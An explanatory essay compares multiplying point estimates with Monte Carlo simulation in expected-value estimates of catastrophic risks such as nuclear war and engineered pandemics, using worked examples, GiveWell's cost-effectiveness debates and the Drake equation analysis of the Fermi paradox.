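# Monte Carlo simulation and point estimates in expected-value calculations of catastrophic risk

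## The calculation and the terms it uses

In risk analysis, the expected value of a hazard is the average harm it would do, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. For catastrophes without precedent, such as a full-scale nuclear war or a laboratory-made pandemic that kills a billion people, analysts often calculate this average by multiplying the yearly chance that something sets the catastrophe off, the chance that it then escalates, and the number of deaths if it does. Nobody knows any of these quantities well. Analysts can use a single estimate for each, or they can give each a spread of possible values and have a computer draw from those spreads many thousands of times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. They disagree about whether the simulation corrects the expected value or mostly adds work.

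### Risk as a chain of factors

The simplest version of the product has two terms. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, defines risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. If the probability is per year, risk is in euros per year when the consequences are measured in euros, and in expected deaths per year when they are measured in deaths. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" because the phrase makes no sense without a time period.

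The calculation has more terms to multiply when the analyst splits the probability into steps. Hellman uses the crash of a Concorde in July 2000 to explain why an analyst would do this. A tyre blew out on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, so a count of past crashes would have put the risk at zero. But the fleet had suffered tyre failures at ten to a hundred times the rate of subsonic aircraft, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. There were therefore data from Concorde's own flights for the first two steps, and an analyst could have borrowed figures from other aircraft for the other two.

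Every step after the first has a conditional probability, which is its chance if the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the first step's probability by these conditional probabilities gives the chance that the whole chain happens. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, applies this to a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis over Cuba. His four steps are an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. The news report *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his figures for the first three steps as 6% a year, 33%, and 10% to 50%. Their product is a chance of nuclear use of about 0.2% to 1% a year. In his 2012 chapter, Hellman gives the range for first use in his 2008 paper as 1% to 50%, which lowers the bottom of the result to about 0.02% a year. He regards the estimate as a lower bound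 because he counted only crises over Cuba.

Work on pandemics uses the same arithmetic. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American research on dangerous pathogens causes a global pandemic. It doubles this because it treats deliberate misuse as about as serious a risk as accident, then multiplies by four because it assumes that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year. The calculation multiplies a range by two single values, and such mixtures are common.

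*Gain-of-Function Research*, an analysis of the ethics of making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, includes an estimate of expected deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of creating a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one high-containment laboratory operates, and the death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion. The expected toll appears as 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The upper figure is the high probability times the high toll. The lower figure is the high probability times the low toll; using the low probability instead would give 200. Ranges are awkward to multiply because they don't show which ends belong together. They may also leave out the real disagreement. Fouchier began from the same data but argued that his laboratory's special precautions lowered the risk, and he arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years.

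Products of this kind are also used outside catastrophe research, for instance in the Drake equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy and in engineers' risk models for nuclear power plants.

### Distributions, averages and dependence

From here on, a *factor* is any one of the uncertain quantities that the analyst multiplies. A *distribution* for a factor gives the values it might have and how probable each one is, so it contains more information than a range. Hellman used ranges in 2008 but now prefers distributions that an analyst obtains by systematically questioning experts, because "somewhere between 0 and 1" gives no information about a probability, while a distribution over the same span can give a good deal. The number of factors in a product is partly the analyst's choice. Hellman would also merge his first two steps into one rate of major crises, since fewer parameters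 leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

A distribution's "typical" value can refer to any of three numbers. The *mean*, or expected value, is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. The *median* is the value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below. The *mode* is the most likely value or, for a continuous quantity, the value at which the distribution's curve peaks. In a symmetrical bell curve, all three are equal.

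They come apart in the *lognormal distribution*, which analysts often use for quantities that they know only to within some multiple. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Write m for its median and σ for the standard deviation of its (natural) logarithm, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how far values spread around their mean. Then

mean = m × e^(σ²/2), and mode = m × e^(−σ²).

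If a lognormally distributed death toll has a median of 10 million and a 5% chance of exceeding 100 million, then σ is about 1.4, the mean is about 27 million and the mode is about 1.4 million. A researcher who gives a "best guess" for this toll might mean the median, the mean or the mode, and the mean is about nineteen times the mode.

A *point estimate* is a single number used to represent an uncertain factor. It may be a mean, a median or a best guess, and it is not always clear which one a published estimate is.

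Two factors are *independent* if learning the value of one would not change an analyst's beliefs about the other. Factors can be independent even though the *events* in Hellman's chain depend heavily on one another. A nuclear weapon is far more likely to go off in a crisis than outside one, but the conditional probabilities already account for that. Suppose an analyst learned that crises were more frequent than she had thought, because the leaders on both sides were reckless. If she then also raised her estimate of the chance that a crisis escalates, the two factors would not be independent for her.

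*Covariance* measures this tendency to move together. It is calculated by subtracting each factor's mean from its value, multiplying the two differences, and averaging the products over all possible combinations of values, weighted by probability. The result is positive if high values of one factor tend to go with high values of the other, negative if high values tend to go with low ones, and zero if the factors are independent. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the *correlation*, which lies between −1 and 1.

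### The two procedures

The first procedure, multiplication of point estimates, is short:

1. List the factors.
2. Choose one number for each.
3. Multiply.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long assessed health risks this way. EPA's *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments* calls the results "single-point" estimates and criticizes them for giving little information about their uncertainty. If every number chosen in step 2 is a mean, the result is called the *product of means*.

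Monte Carlo simulation takes more steps:

1. Give each factor a distribution.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution.
3. Multiply the values and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, typically thousands.
5. Average the recorded results, and look at how widely they spread.

The average in step 5 is the simulation's estimate of the expected value. Carnegie Mellon University's *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024), a handout for a statistics course, shows that this average approaches the true expected value as the number of runs grows. This holds whether the formula in step 3 is a product or something else. If the analyst draws each factor separately, she assumes, even if unintentionally, that the factors are independent. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, notes that simulations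 often make this assumption. If she rejects it, she has to build the dependence into step 2, so that a high draw for one factor makes a high draw for another more likely.

In 1935, according to the Carnegie Mellon handout, the physicist Enrico Fermi was using the Monte Carlo method to simulate the collisions of neutrons with atomic nuclei, with pencil, paper and tables of random numbers. In 1946 Stanislaw Ulam saw that the new electronic computers could do the same work, and he developed the idea with John von Neumann at Los Alamos. Their colleague Nicholas Metropolis suggested the code name, after the casino in Monaco.

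The first procedure does not produce the spread in step 5. Some analysts try to recover it by multiplying twice, once with pessimistic values for every factor and once with optimistic ones. Grilo calculates how far this can mislead. Take three independent lognormal factors, each with a 95th percentile (the value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding) 100 times its 5th percentile. The product of the three 95th percentiles is a million times the product of the three 5th percentiles. But the 95th percentile of the true product is only about 2,900 times its 5th, because three independent factors seldom all take values at the same extreme. The million-fold figure would be right only if the factors always rose and fell together.

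TU Delft's *Monte Carlo simulations for uncertainty propagation* recommends simulation when an analyst needs the full distribution of results, when the model is far from linear, or when the inputs do not follow bell curves. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) tells assessors who run simulations to report the point-estimate calculation as well if they can, so that readers can compare the two.

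### Chance in the world and uncertainty about a probability

Someone who puts the chance of a trigger at 1% a year still doesn't know whether a trigger will happen this year or whether 1% is the right figure.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish frequency from probability. A *frequency* is the share of trials in which an event happens, whether the trials are actually repeated or only imagined. A *probability* is a degree of belief. For example, a person asked about the next toss of a coin answers with one number, the probability of heads. Asked what share of 10,000 tosses will land heads, the same person has to answer with a curve that assigns a probability to each possible share. The mean of that curve is the probability of heads on the next toss, but the curve can't be worked out from that number alone, because 50% fits both a coin known to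 be fair and a coin with an unknown bias that might favor either side.

Nuclear power regulators use different terms for much the same division. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call the randomness of events such as component failures *aleatory* uncertainty and the gaps in the analysts' knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, a model built from chains of failures.) They represent epistemic uncertainty about an input with a distribution that expresses the analysts' degree of belief in each value. Epistemic uncertainty is large for catastrophes. The US National Academies, in a report on the analysis of nuclear risks, note that frequencies are available only where relevant statistics exist. Direct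 experience of nuclear war is sparse, so the uncertainties are wide.

### An invented example

A small example with made-up numbers allows an exact comparison of the procedures. The numbers are not estimates of any real risk. In the example, a catastrophe requires a trigger and then an escalation, and each factor has two equally likely values.

| Factor | Lower value | Higher value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
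| Chance of a trigger, per year | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Chance of escalation, given a trigger | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Deaths, given escalation | 0.2 billion | 1.8 billion | 1 billion |

No real analyst would believe that each factor could take only two values, but this simplification leaves just eight combinations, so anyone can work through them by hand and check what a simulation should find. Kaplan (1981), in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, proposed a similar approach for real risk calculations, replacing single numbers with discrete distributions and ordinary arithmetic with operations on those distributions. The table does not specify whether the factors are independent. The eight combinations are equally likely if they are, but not if high values tend to occur together.

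Both kinds of uncertainty appear here. Whether a trigger happens in a given year is a matter of chance, and the analyst also doesn't know whether its probability is 0.2% or 1.8%. For a bet on one particular year, she can combine the two into a single probability, the mean of 1%. A simulation keeps them separate. A typical run might draw 0.2%, 18% and 1.8 billion and multiply them, which gives the *expected* number of deaths per year if those values are the true ones, not the death toll of a simulated year. An analyst could also simulate individual years by drawing the values and then letting chance decide whether the trigger and the escalation occur. Nearly every run would then end with no deaths. Over enough runs the average would be the same, but the spread would show how much one year can differ from another, whereas the spread in the usual simulation shows how far off the estimate may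 be.

The dispute over whether to use point estimates or simulation is about when the product of the means equals the average that a simulation approaches, and whether any difference is large enough to change a decision. The two are equal when the calculation only multiplies independent factors, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means.

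## The case for multiplying averages

Defenders of point estimates start from this equality because it gives the exact number that a simulation can only approximate. Vasco Grilo also claims that the uncertainty of the result can often be calculated by formula, without a full simulation.

Whether multiplying averages is enough depends on what the result is for. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) describes models that combine the size of a problem, the effect of a program and its cost, mostly by multiplication. GiveWell usually enters a single number for each, and says that because it wants to maximize expected value, each should in theory be a mean. For someone with that aim, two hazards with the same mean are equally bad however different their spreads are, and a simulation helps rank hazards only if it changes their means.

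### Sums and products

A common slip is to justify the product of means by the *linearity of expectation*. Write E[X] for the expected value of X. Linearity is the rule that, for any uncertain quantities X and Y and any fixed numbers a and b,

E[aX + bY] = aE[X] + bE[Y].

X and Y don't have to be independent. The average of ax + by over all possible pairs of values (x, y), weighted by their probabilities, splits into a part that contains only x and a part that contains only y. In the first part, the probabilities of all the pairs with a given x add up to the probability of that x, so it doesn't matter which values of y went with it. The same holds for the second part, with x and y swapped.

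But the rule covers only sums. The mean of a product can depend on how the variables are paired. Let X and Y each be 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that both have a mean of 1. The mean of X + Y is 2 however they are related. The mean of XY is 1 if they are independent, 2 if they always take the same value, and 0 if they always take opposite values. Grilo lists his formulas for sums and products under a single assumption of independence. That assumption is safe, but the formula for the mean of a sum holds without it.

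The rule for products comes from averaging in two stages. Write P(x) for the probability that X has the value x, P(y | x) for the probability of y once X is known to be x, and Σ for a sum over all possible values. Then

E[XY] = Σₓ Σᵧ x × y × P(x) × P(y | x) = Σₓ x × P(x) × E[Y | X = x] = E[X × E[Y | X]].

Here E[Y | X] is the mean of Y for someone who already knows X. If that mean is the same for every value of X, it is simply E[Y], a constant, and it can move outside the sum:

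E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

This condition is slightly weaker than independence. Suppose an analyst believes that if the chance of a trigger is low, the chance of escalation is exactly 10%, and that if the chance of a trigger is high, the chance of escalation is either 0% or 20%, with equal probability. Her two factors are not independent, but her mean for the second is 10% either way, and so the product of means is still exact. (In the language of covariance, the requirement for two factors is that their covariance be zero.)

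### The eight combinations

If the factors in the invented example are independent, its eight combinations are equally likely. Each factor's higher value is nine times its lower one, so each distinct result is nine times the next lower result.

| Factors at their higher value | Number of combinations | Expected deaths per year in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8,000 |
| One | 3 | 72,000 |
| Two | 3 | 648,000 |
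| All three | 1 | 5,832,000 |

The eight results add up to 8,000,000, so their average is 1,000,000. The product of means is 1% × 10% × 1 billion, which is also 1,000,000.

Seven of the eight combinations give a result below the average, and the eighth supplies 73% of it. Someone who looked only at the product of means would not know this, and might suspect that three middling numbers had left out the worst case. They haven't. Each mean is half the lower value plus half the higher value, so the product of means is

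(½ × 0.2% + ½ × 1.8%) × (½ × 2% + ½ × 18%) × (½ × 0.2 billion + ½ × 1.8 billion).

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each combination of the factors' values, each with a weight of ⅛. These include the worst case. Replacing the factors with their means loses the shape of the distribution but keeps the tail's contribution to the average.

With three or more factors, checking them two at a time isn't enough. Suppose that either all three factors are high or exactly one is, and that these four combinations are equally likely. Any two factors are then independent. Knowing that the trigger value is high, for example, leaves the escalation value as likely to be high as low. Yet the average product is (5,832,000 + 3 × 72,000) ÷ 4, or 1,512,000, about 50% more than the product of the means. The error arises because any two factors determine the third. To multiply the three means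 safely, the analyst needs each new factor's mean to stay the same whatever *combination* of values the earlier factors have.

### Several routes to one catastrophe

Risk models usually contain more than one chain of events. A nuclear war might start from a crisis or a false alarm, and a reactor core can melt after many different combinations of failures. The product rule gives the expected harm from each route, and linearity of expectation allows these amounts to be added, so total expected harm is a sum of products.

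A second route in the invented example could begin with a false alarm, which has a mean chance of 0.5% a year and then escalates with a mean chance of 2%. The death toll is the same uncertain factor as before, with a mean of 1 billion. This route adds 0.5% × 2% × 1 billion, or 100,000 expected deaths a year, which brings the total to 1,100,000. The two routes' contributions are not independent, because a higher death toll raises both. This doesn't affect the mean of the total, because linearity of expectation doesn't require the terms to be independent. However, the analyst can't treat one uncertain factor as two independent ones within the same product.

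Nuclear engineers use this structure on a large scale. They look for *minimal cut sets*, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to damage the reactor core. They multiply the probabilities within each cut set and add the products. Adding them double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, but engineers accept this because each cut set is so rare.

According to a 2008 report by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body, quoted in Deng's *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), the point estimates from such a model are means if the events in a cut set are statistically independent, with no shared data behind their probabilities. Deng explains that this is because the product rule applies to each cut set and the results are then summed linearly. He adds that analysts commonly find that the simulation's average almost matches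 the point estimate when they enter means and let the software sample each event separately.

The match is only approximate, and not just because of random error in the simulation. To find the chance that a pump fails during a 24-hour emergency, an engineer usually estimates an hourly failure rate λ and converts it with the formula 1 − e^(−λT), where T is the number of hours. The formula is nonlinear, so its average generally differs from its value at the average λ. When λT is small, however, the formula is nearly equal to λT, which is linear, so the difference is tiny. For a motor-driven pump, Deng gets 0.0139% for both the true mean and the point estimate. For an emergency diesel generator, whose hourly failure rate is over a hundred times higher, the true mean is 1.89% and the point estimate is 1.90%. A reactor model can therefore come very close to satisfying the conditions for multiplying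 means, provided that its events don't share data.

### The probability of a single event

Averaging a probability can seem more questionable than averaging a death toll, because an analyst who thinks the chance of a trigger is either 0.2% or 1.8% doesn't think it is 1%.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, approaches the problem as a decision analyst. He calls the uncertain quantity a "definitive number", meaning the number that a person would adopt as the probability of the event if she knew it. While she doesn't know it, consistency requires her probability for a single occurrence to be the mean of her distribution for the definitive number. Howard rejects some people's suggestion that it should be the median.

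The proof uses linearity and a scoring device. Score the year 1 if there is a trigger and 0 if there isn't, so that the expected score is the probability of a trigger. If the definitive number is p, the expected score is p. Averaging over the possible values of p gives

P(trigger) = E[p] = ½ × 0.2% + ½ × 1.8% = 1%.

Counting gives the same answer. In 2,000 imagined years, 1,000 with the low chance and 1,000 with the high one, about 2 triggers should occur in the low-chance years and 18 in the high-chance years. That makes 20 triggers in 2,000 years, or 1% per year.

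Howard also concludes that anyone who must decide without further information must use the mean. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* (2008) uses this reasoning to criticize official guidance on risks from terrorism to environmental damage, which urges analysts to quantify their uncertainty about probabilities and show it to decision-makers. According to the paper, doing so often has zero *value of information*, the expected improvement in a decision from knowing something before making it. If people must make the final decision with what they know now, describing how unsure they are about a probability doesn't help them.

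The condition about time matters. Suppose that a treaty would remove the whole risk in the invented example for one year, and that the analyst regards its costs as equivalent to 500,000 deaths. If she has to decide today, she supports the treaty because it would prevent 1,000,000 expected deaths, and looking at the eight combinations separately doesn't change her decision. But if she could first learn from a research project which combination is true, she would reject the treaty in the four cases where it prevents 72,000 expected deaths or fewer. On average, this would be worth as much as preventing 222,000 deaths, a figure she can't calculate from the mean.

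Repeated events are another exception. Howard shows that the probability of a given number of occurrences in n similar trials depends on the first n *moments* of the distribution, which are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to the nth power. In the invented example, the chance of a trigger in both of two years is the average of p², which is 0.0164%, whereas squaring the mean would give 0.01%. If a trigger happens in the first year, the analyst should raise her probability for the second from 1% to 1.64%, because the event is evidence that the higher chance is the true one. Howard likewise notes that the failure of one reactor can significantly raise the probability of failure at another. The case for a single number is therefore strongest for one decision about one period, when no more evidence is expected.

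### Effort spent on the inputs

An analyst who can get the expected value by multiplying averages has more time to spend on estimating them. Before 2023, GiveWell had considered using distributions but doubted that they would produce enough useful information to justify the time and added complexity.

Noah Haber, one of the critics who pressed GiveWell to reconsider, warned of the *optimizer's curse*. An organization that funds the programs with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high by chance, especially when the evidence is noisy. Haber recommended that GiveWell run Monte Carlo simulations and judge each program by a low point in its distribution, such as the 20th percentile.

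GiveWell accepts that the danger is real but prefers to correct the inputs. For instance, a long-running trial found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10%. No one has replicated the result, and GiveWell finds it implausibly large given the small effects on things like years of schooling, so it counts only 13% of the effect. If it also used the 20th percentile, it would penalize the program twice for the same doubt. GiveWell has also found that it trusted some inputs too much. It marked down the benefit of insecticide-treated bed nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighboring Nigeria because of mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, but the difference came from averages of very noisy tests. A simulation built around those averages would have repeated the mistake in thousands of runs.

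There is a proper way to let noise affect a mean. Suppose that the analyst's earlier beliefs about a quantity follow a bell curve with mean m₀ and variance v₀ (the *variance* is the square of the standard deviation), and that a new study gives an estimate m₁ whose error also follows a bell curve, with variance v₁. Her revised mean is

(m₀/v₀ + m₁/v₁) ÷ (1/v₀ + 1/v₁).

If she expected an effect of about 1, with a variance of 1, and the study reports 10 with a variance of 9, her new mean is 1.9. A less noisy study would have moved her further. The spread of the evidence matters here because it changes the mean. She adjusts each factor separately, before multiplying them. GiveWell makes such adjustments by judgment rather than with the formula, and admits that it can't check whether they bring it closer to the truth, since it seldom learns the true values.

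GiveWell eventually decided to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for its main inputs and to run simple simulations for its top charities, while still ranking programs by its best guesses. One reason was that it thought asking researchers for a distribution would help it find out whether a "best guess" was really a mean, rather than a median or a mode. This is a problem for the case against simulation, because the product rule is a theorem about means and does not justify multiplying medians or modes.

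### Finding the spread by formula

The argument so far concerns only the expected value. Many analysts run simulations because they also want to know how uncertain the result is, but they can calculate much of this by hand when the result is a product of independent factors.

The variance of X is the mean of X² minus the square of the mean of X. The mean of X² is therefore V(X) + E[X]², where V(X) is the variance. If X and Y are independent, so are X² and Y², and the product rule works for the squares as well. As Grilo sets out, the variance of a product of N independent factors is then

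V(X₁X₂…X_N) = (V(X₁) + E[X₁]²) × … × (V(X_N) + E[X_N]²) − E[X₁]² × … × E[X_N]².

The rule for the variance requires full independence. It can fail when the factors' spreads move together, even if their means stay the same and the rule for the mean still holds.

The formula is easier to use after dividing through by the squared means. Let c be a factor's standard deviation divided by its mean. Then, for the product,

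c² = (1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × … × (1 + c_N²) − 1.

In the invented example, each factor's two values are 80% above and 80% below its mean, so each c is 0.8 and each bracket is 1.64. The product has c² = 1.64³ − 1, or about 3.41, which makes c about 1.85. Since the mean is 1 million deaths a year, the standard deviation is about 1.85 million. Calculating it directly from the eight combinations gives the same figure. With that standard deviation, the average of 10,000 simulation runs would typically miss the true mean by about 18,000 deaths a year.

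Deng uses the two-factor version for backup pumps, and the short formula provides a check on his figures. The failure probability of one pump has a c of 1.41, so 1 + c² is about 3. For three independent pumps, the formula gives the square root of 3³ − 1, or 5.10, which matches Deng's figure. For two pumps, it gives the square root of 3² − 1, or 2.83, but Deng reports 2.0, which seems to be an arithmetic error.

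A standard deviation is a poor description of a lopsided distribution, however. One standard deviation below the mean in the invented example would be minus 850,000 deaths. Percentiles are more informative, and for lognormal factors they too have a simple rule. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, which here all follow bell curves, and the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve is always about 3.29 standard deviations. When independent quantities add, their variances add, so the distances combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Let r be a factor's 95th percentile divided by its 5th, and R the same ratio for the product. Then

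ln R = √((ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + … + (ln r_N)²).

With three factors whose ratios are all 100, this gives R = 100^√3, or about 2,900, which is Grilo's figure. Multiplying the ratios would give a million. Two such factors give an R of about 670, and four give 10,000. When the ratios differ, the widest factor has the most effect on R. Ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000 also multiply to a million, but they give an R of about 5,500, and the widest factor alone would give 1,000.

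The rule determines the product's whole distribution, and not just one range, because a product of independent lognormal factors is also lognormal and its median is the product of their medians. In Grilo's case of three equal factors, the 95th percentile of the product is about 54 times its median.

Catastrophic risks fit the rule less well than this suggests, because some of their factors are probabilities and a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. Suppose an analyst gives the chance of escalation a lognormal distribution with a median of 10% and a ratio of 100. Its 95th percentile is exactly 100%, so she has assigned a 5% chance to the probability being above 100%. The approximation is harmless for a yearly trigger chance of around one in a thousand, but for a step that might well happen, she would do better with a distribution that stays between 0 and 1. The variance formula still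 works with that distribution, although the percentile rule doesn't.

### Simulating one factor at a time

Sometimes a single factor causes the trouble. Grilo proposes a mixed method for such cases, which uses simulation only for quantities that involve one uncertain input:

1. Write the mean of the result in terms of means that each involve only one input.
2. Write the variance in the same way, if it is needed.
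3. Find each of these means and variances, using random draws of that one input where there is no formula.
4. Put the numbers into the expressions from steps 1 and 2.

His example is a result calculated by dividing by several inputs, some of them raised to a power. The analyst then needs the mean of 1/X, which generally differs from 1 divided by the mean of X.

Simulation can also help estimate a death toll. Suppose most deaths in a nuclear war would come from famine, which begins only when smoke from burning cities passes some threshold and then worsens irregularly as the smoke thickens. The analyst may have a distribution for the amount of smoke and a table that converts smoke into deaths, but no formula for mean deaths. She can draw many smoke amounts from the distribution, look up the deaths for each and average the results. She then multiplies that average by the mean chance of a trigger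 and the mean chance of escalation, neither of which she has to simulate.

This is more accurate than a full simulation with the same number of runs, because the only random error comes from the one factor she draws. If the factors have the same spread as in the invented example, she needs less than a fifth as many draws for a given accuracy in the mean. But the factors must still be independent. If the events that make escalation likely would also lead both sides to fire more weapons, the amount of smoke depends on the chance of escalation, and she can't treat the two separately.

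However, Grilo thinks a full Monte Carlo simulation is probably better if the analyst can't express the result through the means and variances of separate inputs.

The question of how soon a working model reaches that limit came up in the comments on Derek Shiller's overview of a cost-effectiveness model from the research group Rethink Priorities. A reader with the username OscarD asked why the model needed simulation. He understood the result to be essentially X × Y × (1/Z), where X is lognormal, Y is normal (a bell curve) and Z follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. He suggested that it should be possible to calculate the exact distribution of the result, with numerical integration if necessary. The mean alone is even easier to calculate if the three are independent. The means of X and Y come straight from their distributions, and if Z has the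 beta parameters e and f, the mean of 1/Z is (e + f − 1)/(e − 1), as long as e is greater than 1.

The developers replied that they wanted flexibility, because an analytic approach "will work until it doesn't, and then it won't work at all". Models change during development, and they hadn't wanted to restrict at the outset what theirs could include. Some parts of it, such as the time until extinction across periods with different levels of risk, looked hard to calculate with a formula. OscarD thought this would be easier than they feared, but he deferred to them because he hadn't seen the code.

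Michael Dickens, who worked on the model as a contractor, had wondered about the same thing during development, but the team lacked the capacity to write good numerical integration. He later tried it in his spare time. Simplifying by formula was fairly easy, but the numerical methods were much harder because code that accepts any distribution has to handle many special cases. He got them to work in tests but never ran the full model on them, because much of its code required every distribution to be a list of random draws.

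## The case for using distributions throughout

The opposing view is that an analyst should keep every uncertain number as a distribution throughout the calculation. In *CBA 301*, a guide to cost-benefit analysis that draws on his years of mentoring analysts, Richard Bruns (2025) tells readers to "never use a point estimate" outside an example calculation. He says every input should be a range or a distribution, and every output should be a confidence interval, which here means a range that probably contains the true value. He tells analysts to start with a wide range and narrow it as they gather data, rather than start with single numbers and add the uncertainty later.

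The best arguments on Bruns's side concern questions that can't be answered with a mean, and he doesn't claim that multiplying means gives the wrong mean. The best-known of these arguments comes from the search for extraterrestrial life.

### Why the galaxy might be empty

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the Fermi paradox needs no explanation, because the appearance of a paradox comes from multiplying point estimates. The paradox is named after Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where all the aliens were. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet astronomers have found none. Some people explain this by supposing that civilisations hide, or that they destroy themselves before they can travel between stars. Any such mechanism would have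 to be extremely reliable, because if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the other 1% might still be numerous.

They begin with an invented case. Nine independent factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, so each has a mean of 0.1. The product of the means is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should therefore have 100 civilisations on average. If the chance at each star really were one in a billion, the chance that every star failed would be

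(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10¹¹) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

With a point estimate for each of the nine factors, an empty galaxy would be almost impossible. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew the factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The two probabilities differ by more than 42 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The simulation also averages 100 civilisations, because the factors are independent and so the product rule holds. The probability for any one star is still one in a billion. Using distributions changes only the probability of a statement about all the stars together.

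Let N be the number of civilisations expected for a given set of factor values. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about e^(−N). The point-estimate method uses the mean of N, which gives e^(−E[N]). The correct method averages e^(−N) over all possible values of N, which gives E[e^(−N)]. The two results are very different because e^(−N) is far from linear. It is 90% when N is 0.1 and 37% when N is 1, but practically zero both when N is 100 and when N is 51,200, the most that these factors allow. Draws with a very high N therefore raise the mean but can't push the chance of an empty galaxy below zero to offset the draws with a low N. Low values are common, since the median of N is only about 9.

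The stars also share the same factors, so if one factor is far below 0.1, all 100 billion stars become less promising at once. Only someone who knew the factors could treat the stars as independent trials. Howard's result for repeated events works the same way, but the error was modest over two years, while with 100 billion stars it makes the point-estimate answer useless.

Scott Alexander, in *SSC Journal Club*, illustrates the argument with a coin flip. Suppose God flipped a coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations if it came up heads and none if it came up tails. The mean is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find the sky empty. Someone who owed a dollar for every civilisation would need the mean to price the debt, so Alexander goes too far in calling it "meaningless" in this case. But it doesn't give the probability that there are no aliens at all.

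### The published estimates and the mean

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. Researchers have published dozens of such estimates, ranging from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues used this disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty. They collected the published values for each factor, drew one at random from each collection, multiplied the seven, and repeated this many times. A single result could therefore combine one author's guess about the origin of life with another's guess about how long civilisations last.

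The resulting distribution has a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100. In 30% of cases N is below 1, which the authors treat as a good approximation to the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Their interval for that figure is 27% to 52%. Of the original published results, 64% were above 100. Taken at face value, any one of those would put the chance of humanity being alone below 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

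Because the simulation drew each factor separately, its mean of 53 million must equal the product of the average published values, apart from random error. Using means instead of other point estimates would therefore make the paradox worse, because an analyst who started from 53 million civilisations would find the silence harder to explain than one who started from the median of 100.

The paper's second calculation replaces the published guesses with the authors' own distributions. Most are log-uniform, so each order of magnitude within the range is equally likely. The means in this table follow from those distributions.

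| Factor | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 21.5 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.39 |
| Earth-like planets per system with planets | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.39 |
| Fraction of those planets with life | from a lognormal rate | 0.5 |
| Fraction of those with intelligence | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.14 |
| Fraction of civilisations that are detectable | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.21 |
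| Years for which a civilisation is detectable | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion | 543 million |

Multiplying the unrounded means gives 27.7 million civilisations, close to the mean of 27 million that Sandberg and colleagues got from their simulation. So multiplication is enough to estimate the expected value here, even though the uncertainties span many orders of magnitude. But multiplying the means doesn't give the median, which is 0.32, or the 52% chance that N is below 1. Multiplying the medians doesn't give the median of N either, since the result is about 2,000 civilisations.

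The 52% depends mainly on the table's row for the start of life, which the authors treat as an event that happens at some unknown rate per planet. They give this rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so in effect life is either almost certain to start on a suitable planet or almost certain not to, with roughly even odds. They base this spread on how little anyone knows about the chemistry, but they chose the exact figure by judgment. If life were certain to start on every suitable planet, the other six factors would leave a chance of only about 10% that N is below 1, which is still far too high for the silence to be a paradox. The reasoning about point estimates therefore depends much less on this assumption than the 52% does.

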